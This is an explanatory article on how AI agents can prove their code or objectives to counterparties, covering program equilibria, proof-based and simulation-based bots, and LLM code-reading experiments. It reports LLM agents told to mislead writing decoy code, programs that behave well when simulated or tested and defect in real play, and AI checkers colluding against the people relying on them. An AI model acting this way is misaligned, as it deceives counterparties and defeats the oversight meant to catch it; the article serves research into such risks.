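# Verifying an AI agent's objectives or code to a counterparty

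## What one side must show the other, and how sure the other must be

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built on a language model, that plans and carries out tasks for a person, company or state, called its principal. It may buy goods, negotiate terms, or write and run programs. When two principals deal with each other through agents, neither built the other's agent, and usually neither can inspect it. Verification means giving the counterparty better evidence of what an agent will do than the principal's word. The prover makes a claim about its own agent, and the verifier checks the claim.

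Many deals fail even though both sides would gain from them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) lists the inability to make credible commitments as a key reason why rational actors sometimes fail to cooperate. A commitment here is a restriction on one's own later actions that the other side can rely on.

### Why a principal gains from an agent that others can check

The standard model of the problem is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in a row in early 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story about prison sentences. In the table, the first number in each cell goes to the player who picks the row.

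| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects). So both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Now suppose each principal sends an agent that can tell what kind of agent it faces. If both agents cooperate with cooperators and defect against everyone else, both principals get 3. A principal that switches to an agent that always defects gets only 1, because the other agent defects in response, so mutual cooperation is stable. When the agents are programs that can read each other's code, game theorists call this a program equilibrium. The stability depends on each agent being able to tell what kind of agent it faces. If one side has only the other's promise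 to rely on, the other can make the same promise, send a defector and hope to get 5. The first side knows this, so it defects too, and both end up back at 1.

Economists reached the same result for human delegates. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1990) shows that when players hire delegates under contracts that everyone knows, every Pareto-optimal outcome, meaning one where no player can do better without another doing worse, can become the unique equilibrium of the delegation game. *Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) argues that under standard assumptions a contract the other side cannot see does not work as a commitment, though it also shows that this result depends on those assumptions. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (Clifton, 2020) applies this approach to AI by treating the agents that developers deploy as the developers' moves in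 a game.

Checkable agents do not only help cooperation. A principal that can prove its agent will carry out a threat has a more effective threat.

### What there is to show

An agent's parts include its weights, code, system prompt and tools. The weights are numbers learned in training. Together with the code that runs them, they determine how the neural network responds to an input. The code also includes the program that stores the agent's memory and passes on its outputs. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator places before each conversation. Tools are other programs the agent can call, such as a payment service or a mail account.

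An agent's conduct depends on its system prompt and tools as well as its weights. Two agents with the same weights will treat a counterparty differently if one is told to honour an agreed price and the other is told to agree and then cancel if a cheaper offer turns up. An agent with the honest prompt but no payment tool will promise money it cannot send. Chan and colleagues therefore distinguish a model from an agent instance, which has its own user, interaction history, memory and tools, and they note that instances of one model can behave differently. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), a paper on securing agents' use of tools, similarly treats an agent's model and its skills as separate parts, either of which someone could swap. A proof about the weights alone thus gives a counterparty rather little information about the particular agent it is dealing with.

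Provers can try to show code, behaviour or an objective, and these are different kinds of evidence.

Showing code means handing over the program or the weights. This may be enough for a ten-line program, where a reader can trace every case, but it is not enough for a large neural network. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between advanced AI systems, compares the problem to understanding the nematode *C. elegans*. Biologists have mapped the connections among the worm's 302 neurons but still mostly cannot explain how they work. A reader of the essay objected that biologists cannot run the worm's wiring because they don't have the strengths of the connections, whereas anyone with an AI system's weights can run the system. The objection is fair, but running the system reveals only what it does in the cases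 someone tries.

Such trials and track records both show how an agent behaved in a limited set of situations, which may not include the ones that matter most. As *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* points out, when early dealings are small and later ones large, even an agent that plans to cheat eventually has good reason to behave honestly at first. A hundred honest small trades are therefore weak evidence that an agent will be honest in a very large one.

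An agent's objective is what its behaviour is directed at across situations, which may differ from what its developer says or intends. Knowing it would help the verifier predict conduct in untested situations, so it is the most valuable thing to show, and probably the hardest. The Center on Long-Term Risk, in a research agenda published under the name of the Effective Altruism Foundation, considers transformative AI systems unlikely to have easily identifiable goals and expects that they will have to signal them through their actions. The verifier would then still have to rely on behaviour. The Prisoner's Dilemma above requires knowing only one conditional behaviour in one game, not an objective. An agreement about what a system will do for years, in circumstances that neither side can list, requires knowing much more.

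### Five claims that must all hold

Full verification has to establish five claims. Any one of them can fail while the other four hold.

1. *The code or weights shown have the stated property.* Suppose a broker hands over the code of a trading agent and states that it never trades ahead of a client's order. An expert reads the code and agrees, but misses a branch that runs only on the last day of the quarter. With a neural network there may be no such line to find. Chan and colleagues advise that a certificate contain only claims about what people can feasibly know about an agent, and they warn that useful bounds on whether an agent will ever violate a safety constraint may be hard to give.

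2. *They are what is running.* The broker shows one program and connects the client to another. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) makes this point about zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement while revealing nothing else: a verifier may learn that some code is safe and still have no assurance that the agent it is dealing with runs that code. Attestation, a signed statement by hardware about which program it is running, has the opposite gap. It ties an output to a specific program, but a verifier that does not know the program learns nothing about whether it is safe.

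3. *Their output decides the action.* The Effective Altruism Foundation agenda illustrates this with two robots that play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. Each has a program that the other can read, and both make their moves by pressing a button at the same moment. Both programs may return "cooperate". Unless someone verifies that a program's output actually causes its robot to press the corresponding button, a robot can still press the other one. A commercial version is an agent that approves a refund which a second system, out of the customer's sight, then blocks.

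4. *They will not be replaced.* The verifier inspects an honest agent on Monday, and on Tuesday the principal installs a different one. Even a commitment trained into the weights gives no protection if, as Chan and colleagues observe, the user can simply shut the agent down.

5. *The principal has no other agent that undoes the promise.* A firm's agent agrees to stay out of an auction, and a second agent, registered under another name, enters it. Chan and colleagues cite a person who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music synthetically and setting up fake accounts to stream it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisations, notes that reputation records depend on persistent identity, because an agent could otherwise return under a fresh one. No inspection of the first agent, however thorough, can establish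 this claim. The relevant facts lie elsewhere in the principal's affairs.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) addresses the third claim by checking the agent's actions instead of the agent itself. It proposes running the agent in a sandbox called the Airlock, which blocks any tool call that lacks a valid, machine-checkable proof that the call respects the contract. In the paper's example, a travel agency's agent arranges a three-night trip for a family with a budget of 2,000 euros and a minimum hotel rating of 7 out of 10. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no qualifying rating, so no proof passes the check, and the booking fails without anyone having to discover the agent's motive.

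The parties must still trust the proof checker, the Airlock's open software and the formal descriptions of what the tools do in the world, and they must verify that the Airlock is running the right build. So they still need the first two claims, but about a fairly small open program instead of a large opaque model, which is real progress. The method covers only what the contract places under the Airlock's control, so it doesn't protect against a second agent outside it. The parties also have to write their agreement in a formal language and, for matters of judgement such as the quality of a hotel, appoint an expert procedure in advance.

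The fourth claim resembles a problem in the economics of delegation, where replacing an agent's instructions is called renegotiation. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2008), in *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts*, analyze a bargaining game. The first player proposes a split, either 2 for herself and 1 for the second player or the reverse, and a refusal leaves both with 0. The second player, the principal, would like to send a delegate whose contract makes him refuse the worse split. If the first player believed the contract would hold, she would offer the better split. But if she proposes the worse one anyway, refusing would forfeit a gain that the principal and his delegate could share, so they rewrite the contract and accept. She foresees this, so the contract does not deter her. Gerratana and Koçkesen show that in some games part of the commitment survives if the principal cannot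 see the other side's move, because the delegate then has trouble convincing the principal that a new contract is an improvement. An operator who can rewrite a system prompt in a minute, alone and unseen, faces very little of that difficulty.

### How sure the verifier must be

No check is perfect, so the verifier needs to know how good is good enough. Let q be the probability, after a passed check, that the check is genuine: all five claims hold and the agent really does cooperate with cooperators. If the verifier cooperates, it gets 3 with probability q and 0 otherwise, which is 3q on average. If it defects, it gets 1 in either case, since a genuine agent answers defection with defection. Cooperation is worthwhile if 3q is at least 1, so

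q ≥ (1 − 0) / (3 − 0) = 1/3.

That threshold is low, but it rises quickly with the damage cheating can do. If being cheated yields −100 instead of 0, the condition becomes 3q − 100(1 − q) ≥ 1, and q must be at least 101/103, about 98%. So a check that is good enough for buying office supplies may be useless between states that fear an attack.

Having five claims makes this harder, because q is the probability that all of them hold. If the claims were independent and equally likely, the verifier would need about 80% confidence in each for q to reach one third, and about 99.6% in each for q to reach 98%.

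How reliable a check must be also depends on how many of the agents being checked are honest. Suppose honest agents always pass and the check catches a cheat with probability d. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a passing agent is honest are the odds before the check divided by (1 − d). If half of the agents are honest, a verifier that needs 98% confidence needs a check that catches about 98% of cheats. If nine in ten are honest, catching about 82% is enough. But a certificate may attract dishonest applicants. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not conduct the checks it claimed to make. One study found that the sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

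The same d gives the second threshold, which concerns the prover's incentives. A principal that sends a disguised defector gets 5 if the check misses it. If the check catches it, the verifier defects and the principal gets 1. Honesty yields 3. Cheating does not pay if 5(1 − d) + d is at most 3, so

d ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 1/2.

A check that catches cheats half the time therefore deters them in this game. The threshold depends on the cheat's gain, not the victim's loss. If undetected cheating brought 50 instead of 5, d would have to be 47/49, or about 96%. False alarms also raise the threshold, because they make honesty less rewarding. If the check wrongly fails one honest agent in ten, d must reach 55%. Capraro and Halpern (2016) use a related idea to explain why people cooperate in such games. Their "translucent" players each believe that the other may see them switch to defection.

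Deterrence works only if the verifier acts on what the check reveals, and game theorists disagree about how safe it is to assume that it will. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in observing a first mover's choice eliminates the advantage of committing to it. A second mover who is already certain what the first will do dismisses any contrary signal as an error, so the first mover can deviate without consequence. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* argues that this result depends on ruling out random choices. If players can randomise, Bagwell's game also has an equilibrium close to full commitment when the noise is small. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment on four versions of a similar game with varying signal quality, and the results for experienced players did not support Bagwell's prediction. On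 this evidence, small errors look tolerable if the verifier keeps some doubt about what it will find.

The cost of checking may be the harder problem. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, if the second mover must pay even a little to observe the first mover's action, equilibrium payoffs are the same as if that action were unobservable. If a verifier expects honesty, it has no reason to pay for a check, and the prover, expecting no check, then has no reason to be honest. This favors checks that run automatically and cost almost nothing. Web browsers already flag sites that lack a secure connection, and Chan and colleagues suggest that a certification system could similarly warn agents away from counterparties that lack certain safeguards.

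## Language models that read each other's programs

The most direct way for an agent to show what it will do is to hand over its program before play begins. Moshe Tennenholtz turned this idea into a game in 2004. Each player submits a program that receives the text of the other player's program as input and outputs a move, either cooperate or defect.

A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither player can gain by changing only their own program. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) write this condition for player 1 as U₁(p, q) ≥ U₁(p′, q) for every other program p′, where U₁(p, q) is what player 1 earns when the players submit p and q. The corresponding condition must also hold for player 2.

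Two programs that always defect still form an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, because each defects whatever program the other side submits. Whether two programs can also sustain cooperation depends on how they check each other.

### Matching text, searching for proofs, and simulating

CliqueBot, which goes back to Tennenholtz, compares text.

```
CliqueBot(opponent):
    if opponent is character for character the same as CliqueBot:
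        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

With the payoffs used earlier, two copies of CliqueBot get 3 each. The pair is an equilibrium because CliqueBot defects against any other program, which leaves the player who submitted it with at most 1. CliqueBot compares text without interpreting it, so a renamed variable or an extra space is enough to make two programs with the same rule defect. If two companies wrote the rule independently, their programs would never cooperate, so the companies would have to agree on the exact text in advance.

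DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell described in 2022, looks at what the opponent does instead of how the opponent's code is written.

```
DupocBot(k)(opponent):
    search all proofs of at most k symbols for a proof that
        "opponent cooperates with DupocBot(k)"
    if the search finds one:
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
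```

The proofs use a fixed formal system, a version of ordinary arithmetic. As long as that system proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Critch and his co-authors showed that two copies of DupocBot(k) cooperate with each other when k is large. This is less obvious because each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that they both cooperate, which seems circular. The result relies on a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let A be the sentence "DupocBot(k) cooperates with DupocBot(k)". By Löb's theorem, if a formal system can prove "if A has a proof, then A is true", it can also prove A. DupocBot's code supplies the premise, because if a proof of A with at most k symbols exists, the search finds it and the program cooperates, which makes A true. This reasoning can be carried out within the formal system, so the system proves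 A. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length ensures that the proof fits within k symbols once k is large enough.

The short proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L has a proof, then A". If L has a proof, the system proves that conditional. It can also prove that L has a proof, so it proves A, and A is then true by the theorem's premise. This establishes "if L has a proof, then A", which is equivalent to L. So L has a proof, and therefore A does too.

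DupocBot's search is finite but far too long to carry out, so Duclaux and colleagues prove theorems about what DupocBot would do instead of running it. They check those theorems with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The argument that DupocBot cooperates with itself shows that a large enough k exists but doesn't compute it. An opponent can also be written to target DupocBot specifically. DupocTrollBot cooperates with every program, even one that always defects, unless it can prove that the opponent is an exact copy of DupocBot. When DupocTrollBot and DupocBot meet, both defect.

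DupocBot also defects against some programs that cooperate by default. One is CupodBot, which is the same program with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped, so it cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Duclaux and colleagues solved the open problem of how the two play against each other, for their formal system. Swapping the two words throughout any proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so each program's search succeeds exactly when the other's does, and the two make opposite moves. Since DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, it must defect while CupodBot cooperates, which gives CupodBot the worst payoff in the game.

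A program can avoid proofs by simulating its opponent and copying its move, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld solved this with epsilon-grounded FairBot, which cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε (epsilon) and otherwise simulates its opponent as before.

```
FairBot(ε)(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
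        run opponent with FairBot(ε) as its input
        make the same move
```

When two copies of FairBot meet, each simulation starts another inside it. At every level, there is a chance ε that the chain stops with cooperation, which all the levels above then copy. The chain has 1/ε levels on average. However, FairBot also cooperates with a defector with probability ε, so the defector earns 5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε on average. With ε at 1%, the chain averages 100 levels, and a defector averages 1.04 instead of the 3 it could have earned by cooperating.

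An opponent might do better by cooperating only some of the time. If it cooperates with probability p, its average payoff is

1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)p − (1 − ε)p².

For any ε up to one third, this is highest at p = 1, where it equals 3. No program can then do better than by cooperating, and two FairBots are in equilibrium.

The calculation assumes that the opponent behaves the same way in the simulation as in the real game. A program that could tell the difference, for example from the time of day or its access to a live payment system, could cooperate when simulated, defect in the real game and get 5. Similarly, Duclaux and colleagues point out that a program can misbehave undetected on any input it can distinguish from a test input. The opponent must also take little enough compute to simulate many times.

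### Whether a language model can read an opponent's code

The few attempts to play such games with arbitrary programs went badly at first. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) recounts a 2013 tournament in which entrants' programs received each other's source code. Analysing that code was so unreliable that the top three finishers ignored it and played at random. A tournament the following year instead gave entrants a built-in, isolated way to simulate opponents. Those entrants had to decide in advance how their programs would examine code they had never seen, whereas a language model can read the code when it arrives.

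*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses a benchmark called SPARC to measure how well models can predict a program's behavior from its code. SPARC contains 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, taken from Axelrod, a public library of such strategies. The programs are 23 to 278 lines long, with an average of 76. The model sees one program and must say whether it will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner determined the correct answers by running the programs.

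A model might recognise a famous strategy by its name without following its logic, so each program comes in three versions. The original keeps its names. The masked version removes comments and replaces class names (the library's labels for its strategies) with meaningless ones. The obfuscated version also replaces the names of functions, variables and parameters with random strings, though traces of the original strategy name survive in about 2% of programs.

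| Model | Original | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Kimi K2, step by step | 86.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B), step by step | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |
| Mistral Small, step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
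| Mistral Small, immediate answer | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The best models score only a few points lower when the names are removed, so they seem to follow the logic. Reasoning matters a great deal. Mistral Small is right less than half the time when it must answer at once, but about four times in five when it works through the code first. All these models are more than a year old, and newer ones would probably score higher.

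Models were significantly less accurate on the 85 programs that use chance. The labels may explain part of that gap. A program that defects at random in one round out of twenty has about a 60% chance of not defecting in ten rounds, so whether it is labeled cooperative is partly luck. But a counterparty faces the same difficulty, because the code of such a program determines only the probability that it will defect.

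If half of the programs are cooperative and o4-mini's errors fall evenly on both kinds, its 88% accuracy means that a program it judges cooperative is cooperative with probability 0.88. That is well above the one third required in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, but far below the 98% required when a betrayal means a loss of 100. The real probability could be higher or lower, since overall accuracy doesn't separate missed defectors from false alarms.

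The bigger reservation is that nobody wrote these 239 programs to fool a reader. Renaming variables removes hints without planting false ones. The test also covers only ten rounds against one very simple opponent, so a program that cooperates for ten rounds and defects in the eleventh passes.

### Agents that write programs for each other to read

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also ran games in which one side had a reason to mislead. Two agents, both built on the model Kimi K2, played ten matches in a row and wrote a new Python program for each. Before writing, an agent saw its opponent's previous program and the results so far. During the match, each program also received the opponent's current code as text. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner repeated every pairing ten times.

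Each agent had one of three instructions. Some were told only to maximise their score. Others were told to maximise it as cooperatively as they could, without deception, while defending themselves against exploitation. The rest were allowed to mislead their opponent whenever that helped them, including through the logic or presentation of their code.

They played two games, a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, each player has a colour, and red and blue coins appear on a small grid. A player gains a point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. Cooperating therefore means leaving the other player's coins alone. Simple strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma are very common in the models' training data, whereas the Coin Game requires some spatial planning.

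Deceptive agents did not substantially outperform their opponents in either game. According to GPT-4o's classification of the programs, they attempted exploitation more often than the other agents and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency. All three kinds of agent generally did best against cooperative partners. The cooperative agents lost only a moderate amount to the other two kinds.

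In the Coin Game, one deceptive agent worked out that its opponent always chased coins by a fixed rule, and it planned to predict the opponent's next step and choose the best reply. To hide this, it intended to include a decoy function that looked like a simple coin-chasing rule and a comment describing the program as a slightly improved version of that rule. The finished program has neither. Its last lines loop over the possible moves and compute the opponent's reply to each, so anyone who reads the code can see the strategy.

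That is mildly encouraging, but weak evidence about deception in general, because the same model wrote the programs on both sides and so no agent faced a much more capable author. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to compute how a mixed population would change if the more successful kinds of agent became more common, and those results are less reassuring. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers took over completely. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

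It is also unclear how much the open code contributed. The programs drew most on their opponent's code in the first match, and much less afterwards. Agents kept adapting to what they had seen (GPT-4o classified only 9.9% of the later programs as independent of the opponent's last one), but the programs themselves mostly reacted to moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which cooperates first, then copies the opponent's last move, and needs no access to code. Since Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner report no comparison games with hidden code, the experiment cannot separate the effect of transparency from that of repetition.

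A smaller experiment in the same paper tested a looser version of CliqueBot's identical-text requirement. Pairs of agents built on DeepSeek-V3 each wrote, without coordinating, a program that would cooperate with programs similar to itself. Over ten runs of twenty rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. The result suggests that agents writing programs independently can avoid CliqueBot's brittleness, at least when both use the same model and instructions. But the instructions also recommended starting with cooperation and falling back on something like tit-for-tat, which would produce much of this cooperation without any similarity check.

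### When a program sees only part of its opponent

In most real dealings, neither side gets the other's complete code. A company may be able to query a rival's model without seeing its weights, or may know only which family the model belongs to. Duclaux and colleagues represent this partial knowledge by giving each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief is a list of candidate programs with a probability for each.

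Duclaux and colleagues use eight programs in their experiments. Two always make the same move, four simulate the opponent against simple test programs, and the other two are DupocBot and CupodBot. Players get 2 each for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 3 and its victim −1. The researchers derive what each program does against every other program and then compute the equilibria, without having a language model play the game.

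With full transparency, the game has equilibria with full cooperation and with no cooperation, and one in between where both sides cooperate with probability 11/18. To see which one a population would reach, Duclaux and colleagues started from 1,000 random mixtures of the eight programs and let the higher-scoring programs spread. Every mixture ended in full cooperation, with DupocBot surviving. When they added DupocTrollBot and a similar program aimed at CupodBot, 97.5% of mixtures did.

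They make each belief about the opponent less precise by spreading it over programs that resemble the true one. One version measures resemblance by counting the opponents against which two programs act differently, and the other by comparing the structure of their source code. A candidate at distance d from the true program gets a probability proportional to exp(−d/T), so a higher T spreads the belief more widely.

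They then measure transparency from 0 to 1, as the share of the initial uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. With eight equally likely programs, the initial uncertainty is three bits, so a transparency of 0.5 means that the signal supplies one and a half bits on average.

A program in this game checks whether each candidate would cooperate with it. It adds up the probabilities of the candidates that would, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold, its level of caution. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation becomes an equilibrium.

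| Caution | Signal based on behaviour | Signal based on source code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Cooperation appears abruptly as transparency rises. With the behavioural signal and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it. Below the thresholds, populations settle on defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycle and cooperate about a fifth of the time.

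The bottom two rows matter most for high-stakes dealings. A verifier that needs 98% confidence falls between them, where the required transparency rises from 0.66 or 0.79 towards complete knowledge of the opponent.

These thresholds describe how one decision rule responds to blur, and are little guide to how much information cooperation needs in principle. The blurred belief always gives the highest probability to the true opponent, so a program that picked the likeliest candidate would identify its opponent at any transparency above zero, but none of the eight does this. The thresholds also depend on an unsolved problem in logic, namely how long a proof must be to show that another program's proof search fails. Duclaux and colleagues assume that such proofs do not fit within the programs' limits. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but there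 is no longer a single clean threshold.

A theorem in the same paper probably carries over better than the numbers. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other side but makes whatever move the player likes. Then the pure equilibria of the program game, those in which nobody randomises, give exactly the outcomes of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. If I can swap in a lookalike that makes my best move, your response stays the same because you see no difference. So in equilibrium I must already be making my best move, and so must you. No amount of disclosure by a principal supports new cooperation if the agent could look the same and still act differently.

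Duclaux and colleagues worry that AI systems assigned to check one another could cooperate, which would be collusion against the people relying on them. They are not recommending transparency, and for the designer of such a system, the same result is a reason to limit what the agents can learn about each other.

### Strategies written in prose

Glass moves a step further from code. He argues that one party's knowledge of another's strategy usually comes from an investigation, and that a written description is the general form of what an investigation produces. In his game, each player submits a document of at most 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words). A language model reads both documents and applies one player's strategy to the other.

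The game is a dictator game. One player, the dictator, receives 60 units and either splits them equally or keeps everything, and the recipient has no move. Payoffs are logarithmic, so 30 units are worth 3.43, 60 are worth 4.11 and receiving nothing is worth 0. Keeping everything instead of splitting therefore raises the dictator's payoff by 0.68 and lowers the recipient's by 3.43. Each of the nine strategies played dictator against all nine, including itself, which makes 81 decisions.

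Mirror, which shares exactly when the recipient would share with it, came first with 59.06 points. A strategy that always shares scored 48.08 and was the only one to share with the strategy that always takes, which finished last with 40.43.

The readings were fairly consistent across models. GPT-5.6 Sol's decisions matched 79 of the 81 originally made by Claude Opus 4.6, and Claude Fable 5's matched 78. All the disagreements concerned borderline questions, such as whether a strategy counts as subsidising exploiters. Agreement between models shows that they read a document the same way, but it doesn't show that the document is true.

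Glass observes that when Mirror meets a copy of itself, "share if the other would share" is consistent with both mutual sharing and mutual taking. Löb's theorem settles the corresponding puzzle for DupocBot, but nothing in Mirror's text settles this one. The judging model happened to choose sharing, which Glass attributes to the judge rather than the strategy. Two companies that relied on such documents would also have to agree on who interprets them.

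Agents can also understand each other perfectly and still fail to cooperate. The second-placed strategy, Cooperation coalition, refuses to share with anyone too generous, because generosity helps exploiters. Chivalry, in third place, treats each recipient as that recipient would treat an unconditional sharer. Both strategies share with Mirror and with copies of themselves, and both punish the constant taker. But they take from each other every time, because they disagree about how to treat an unconditional sharer.

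### From short programs to real agents

All of these results depend on programs and documents that are short enough to read, and on game rules that guarantee that what a player submits is what runs. The rules also make the program's output the player's move and prevent the player from replacing the program during the match. As a result, the experiments with language models test mainly one of the five claims that a verifier needs, which is whether a reader can tell what the code does.

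A neural network's weights can't be read the way SPARC's 76 lines can. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge the gap between their toy programs and large networks, and hope that research into the internal workings of models will help close it. The repeated games suggest a way around it. Kimi K2 is as opaque as any other large model, but its opponent only had to understand a short Python program that Kimi K2 had written and that then controlled its moves. In a real deal, an agent could likewise negotiate as a language model and then bind itself through a small program that both sides can read. It would still have to show that this program is running and controls the outcome, which is difficult but far easier than explaining a network.

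This suits promises that fit in a few lines, such as releasing a payment once a delivery is confirmed, or matching a rival's price but never undercutting it. It doesn't suit a promise about how an agent will carry out months of open-ended work. If the short program has to call a language model for every judgement, its behaviour again depends on the opaque model. Glass makes the related point that when a program sends an opponent's code to an AI system for analysis, the program around the model does almost nothing. Reading a strategy also doesn't reveal private facts that a deal may depend on, such as how strong a country's army is.

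Even for short programs, experiments have not yet tested sides of unequal ability. In a real negotiation, one side may have a much better model than the other and may spend months writing a program whose harmful branch looks like an ordinary error check. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest formal verification, in which a machine checks a proof that the program has a stated property, but they did not test it. Formal verification would help the weaker side in particular, because checking a finished proof takes far less skill than finding the hidden branch.

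## Handing over a copy of the agent, or building a new one together

A principal whose agent is too complex to read could give the other side a copy of it. Researchers who study conflict between advanced AI systems proposed this in 2022 as a reason for optimism. Each system could copy itself and let its counterpart examine the copy until the counterpart understood what commitments the original had made. Human negotiators can't provide duplicates of themselves to be questioned repeatedly, with their memories wiped after each session.

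The holder of such a copy can test it without understanding its weights. The holder can put the copy in an invented situation, such as one where the copy could keep a deposit and never deliver, watch what it does, then reset it and change one detail. FairBot does something similar for a single move.

### Whether the copy is genuine

A reader of the proposal asked how anyone would know that the copy was genuine. The researchers agreed that the question was important and that the case for optimism can sound too strong when it skips the practical difficulties. They knew of no work on games between readable programs that explains how one agent could get enough evidence that it has the other's actual code. Their optimism depended on the assumption that very advanced systems might find solutions people can't foresee. They conceded that such systems might equally find unforeseeable ways to deceive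 each other, and they were unsure whether verification or deception would benefit more as the systems became more capable.

Any number of tests on the copy would give evidence only about the copy. Other readers suggested that an agent could give the counterparty access to the machines it communicates from, so that the counterparty can read the code where it runs. That would help with the second of the five claims, that the code shown is the code running. But those machines might hold only a tame version of a more powerful system kept elsewhere, and other copies could stay offline until a certain date or signal. The counterparty would have to keep track of all of them.

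In an online discussion, *How could AIs see each other's source code?*, one participant suggests attaching instruments to the processor, extracting the contents of its memory and working out the program from them, though he admits this isn't realistic for the hardware that runs current AI systems. Another proposes logs that the counterparty can audit at any time, but points out that they could prove only that certain code is running, not that no other code is running alongside it.

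To rule out other code, the verifier must know how much computing power the prover has. Say the prover has 100 machines and the agreed program needs 60. The verifier could demand that the other 40 work on a puzzle that is hard to solve and easy to check. But if the prover secretly owns 150 machines, or has found a way to run the program on 30, it still has spare capacity for other code. The demand also leaves an honest prover with no spare computing power, so the participant who suggested it could imagine using it only for short periods or between a strong party and a weak one.

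### What the holder of a genuine copy can do with it

Solving the true-copy problem would create another problem for the discloser, because a true copy reveals much more than whether the agent keeps its promises. For example, a seller's agent might accept any price of $60,000 or more, while the buyer is willing to pay up to $100,000. If they split the difference, the price is $80,000 and each gains $20,000. But a buyer with a copy of the seller's agent can negotiate with it repeatedly before making a real offer. The buyer may learn that the agent never walks away from $61,000, and that it gives in sooner when told about a rival offer. The buyer then offers $61,000, and the seller gains $1,000 instead of $20,000.

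In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other and learn its move before choosing a reply. They prove that in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the option to simulate never hurts the simulator and never helps the player it simulates. Haggling over a price is close to zero-sum once both sides know that some deal is worth making.

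The result changes when distrust prevents the deal. In the main example, Alice considers letting an AI system from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. If the system cooperates, it earns a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble share equally. But Bobble may have instructed it to fake a malfunction and take all $150,000. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to simulate the system and find out which it will do. The table gives the payoffs in thousands of dollars, Alice's first.

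| | Bobble's AI cooperates | Bobble's AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates, and trusts only a cooperator | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without the third row, Alice walks out. If she trusted the system, Bobble would do better by defecting, and she knows it.

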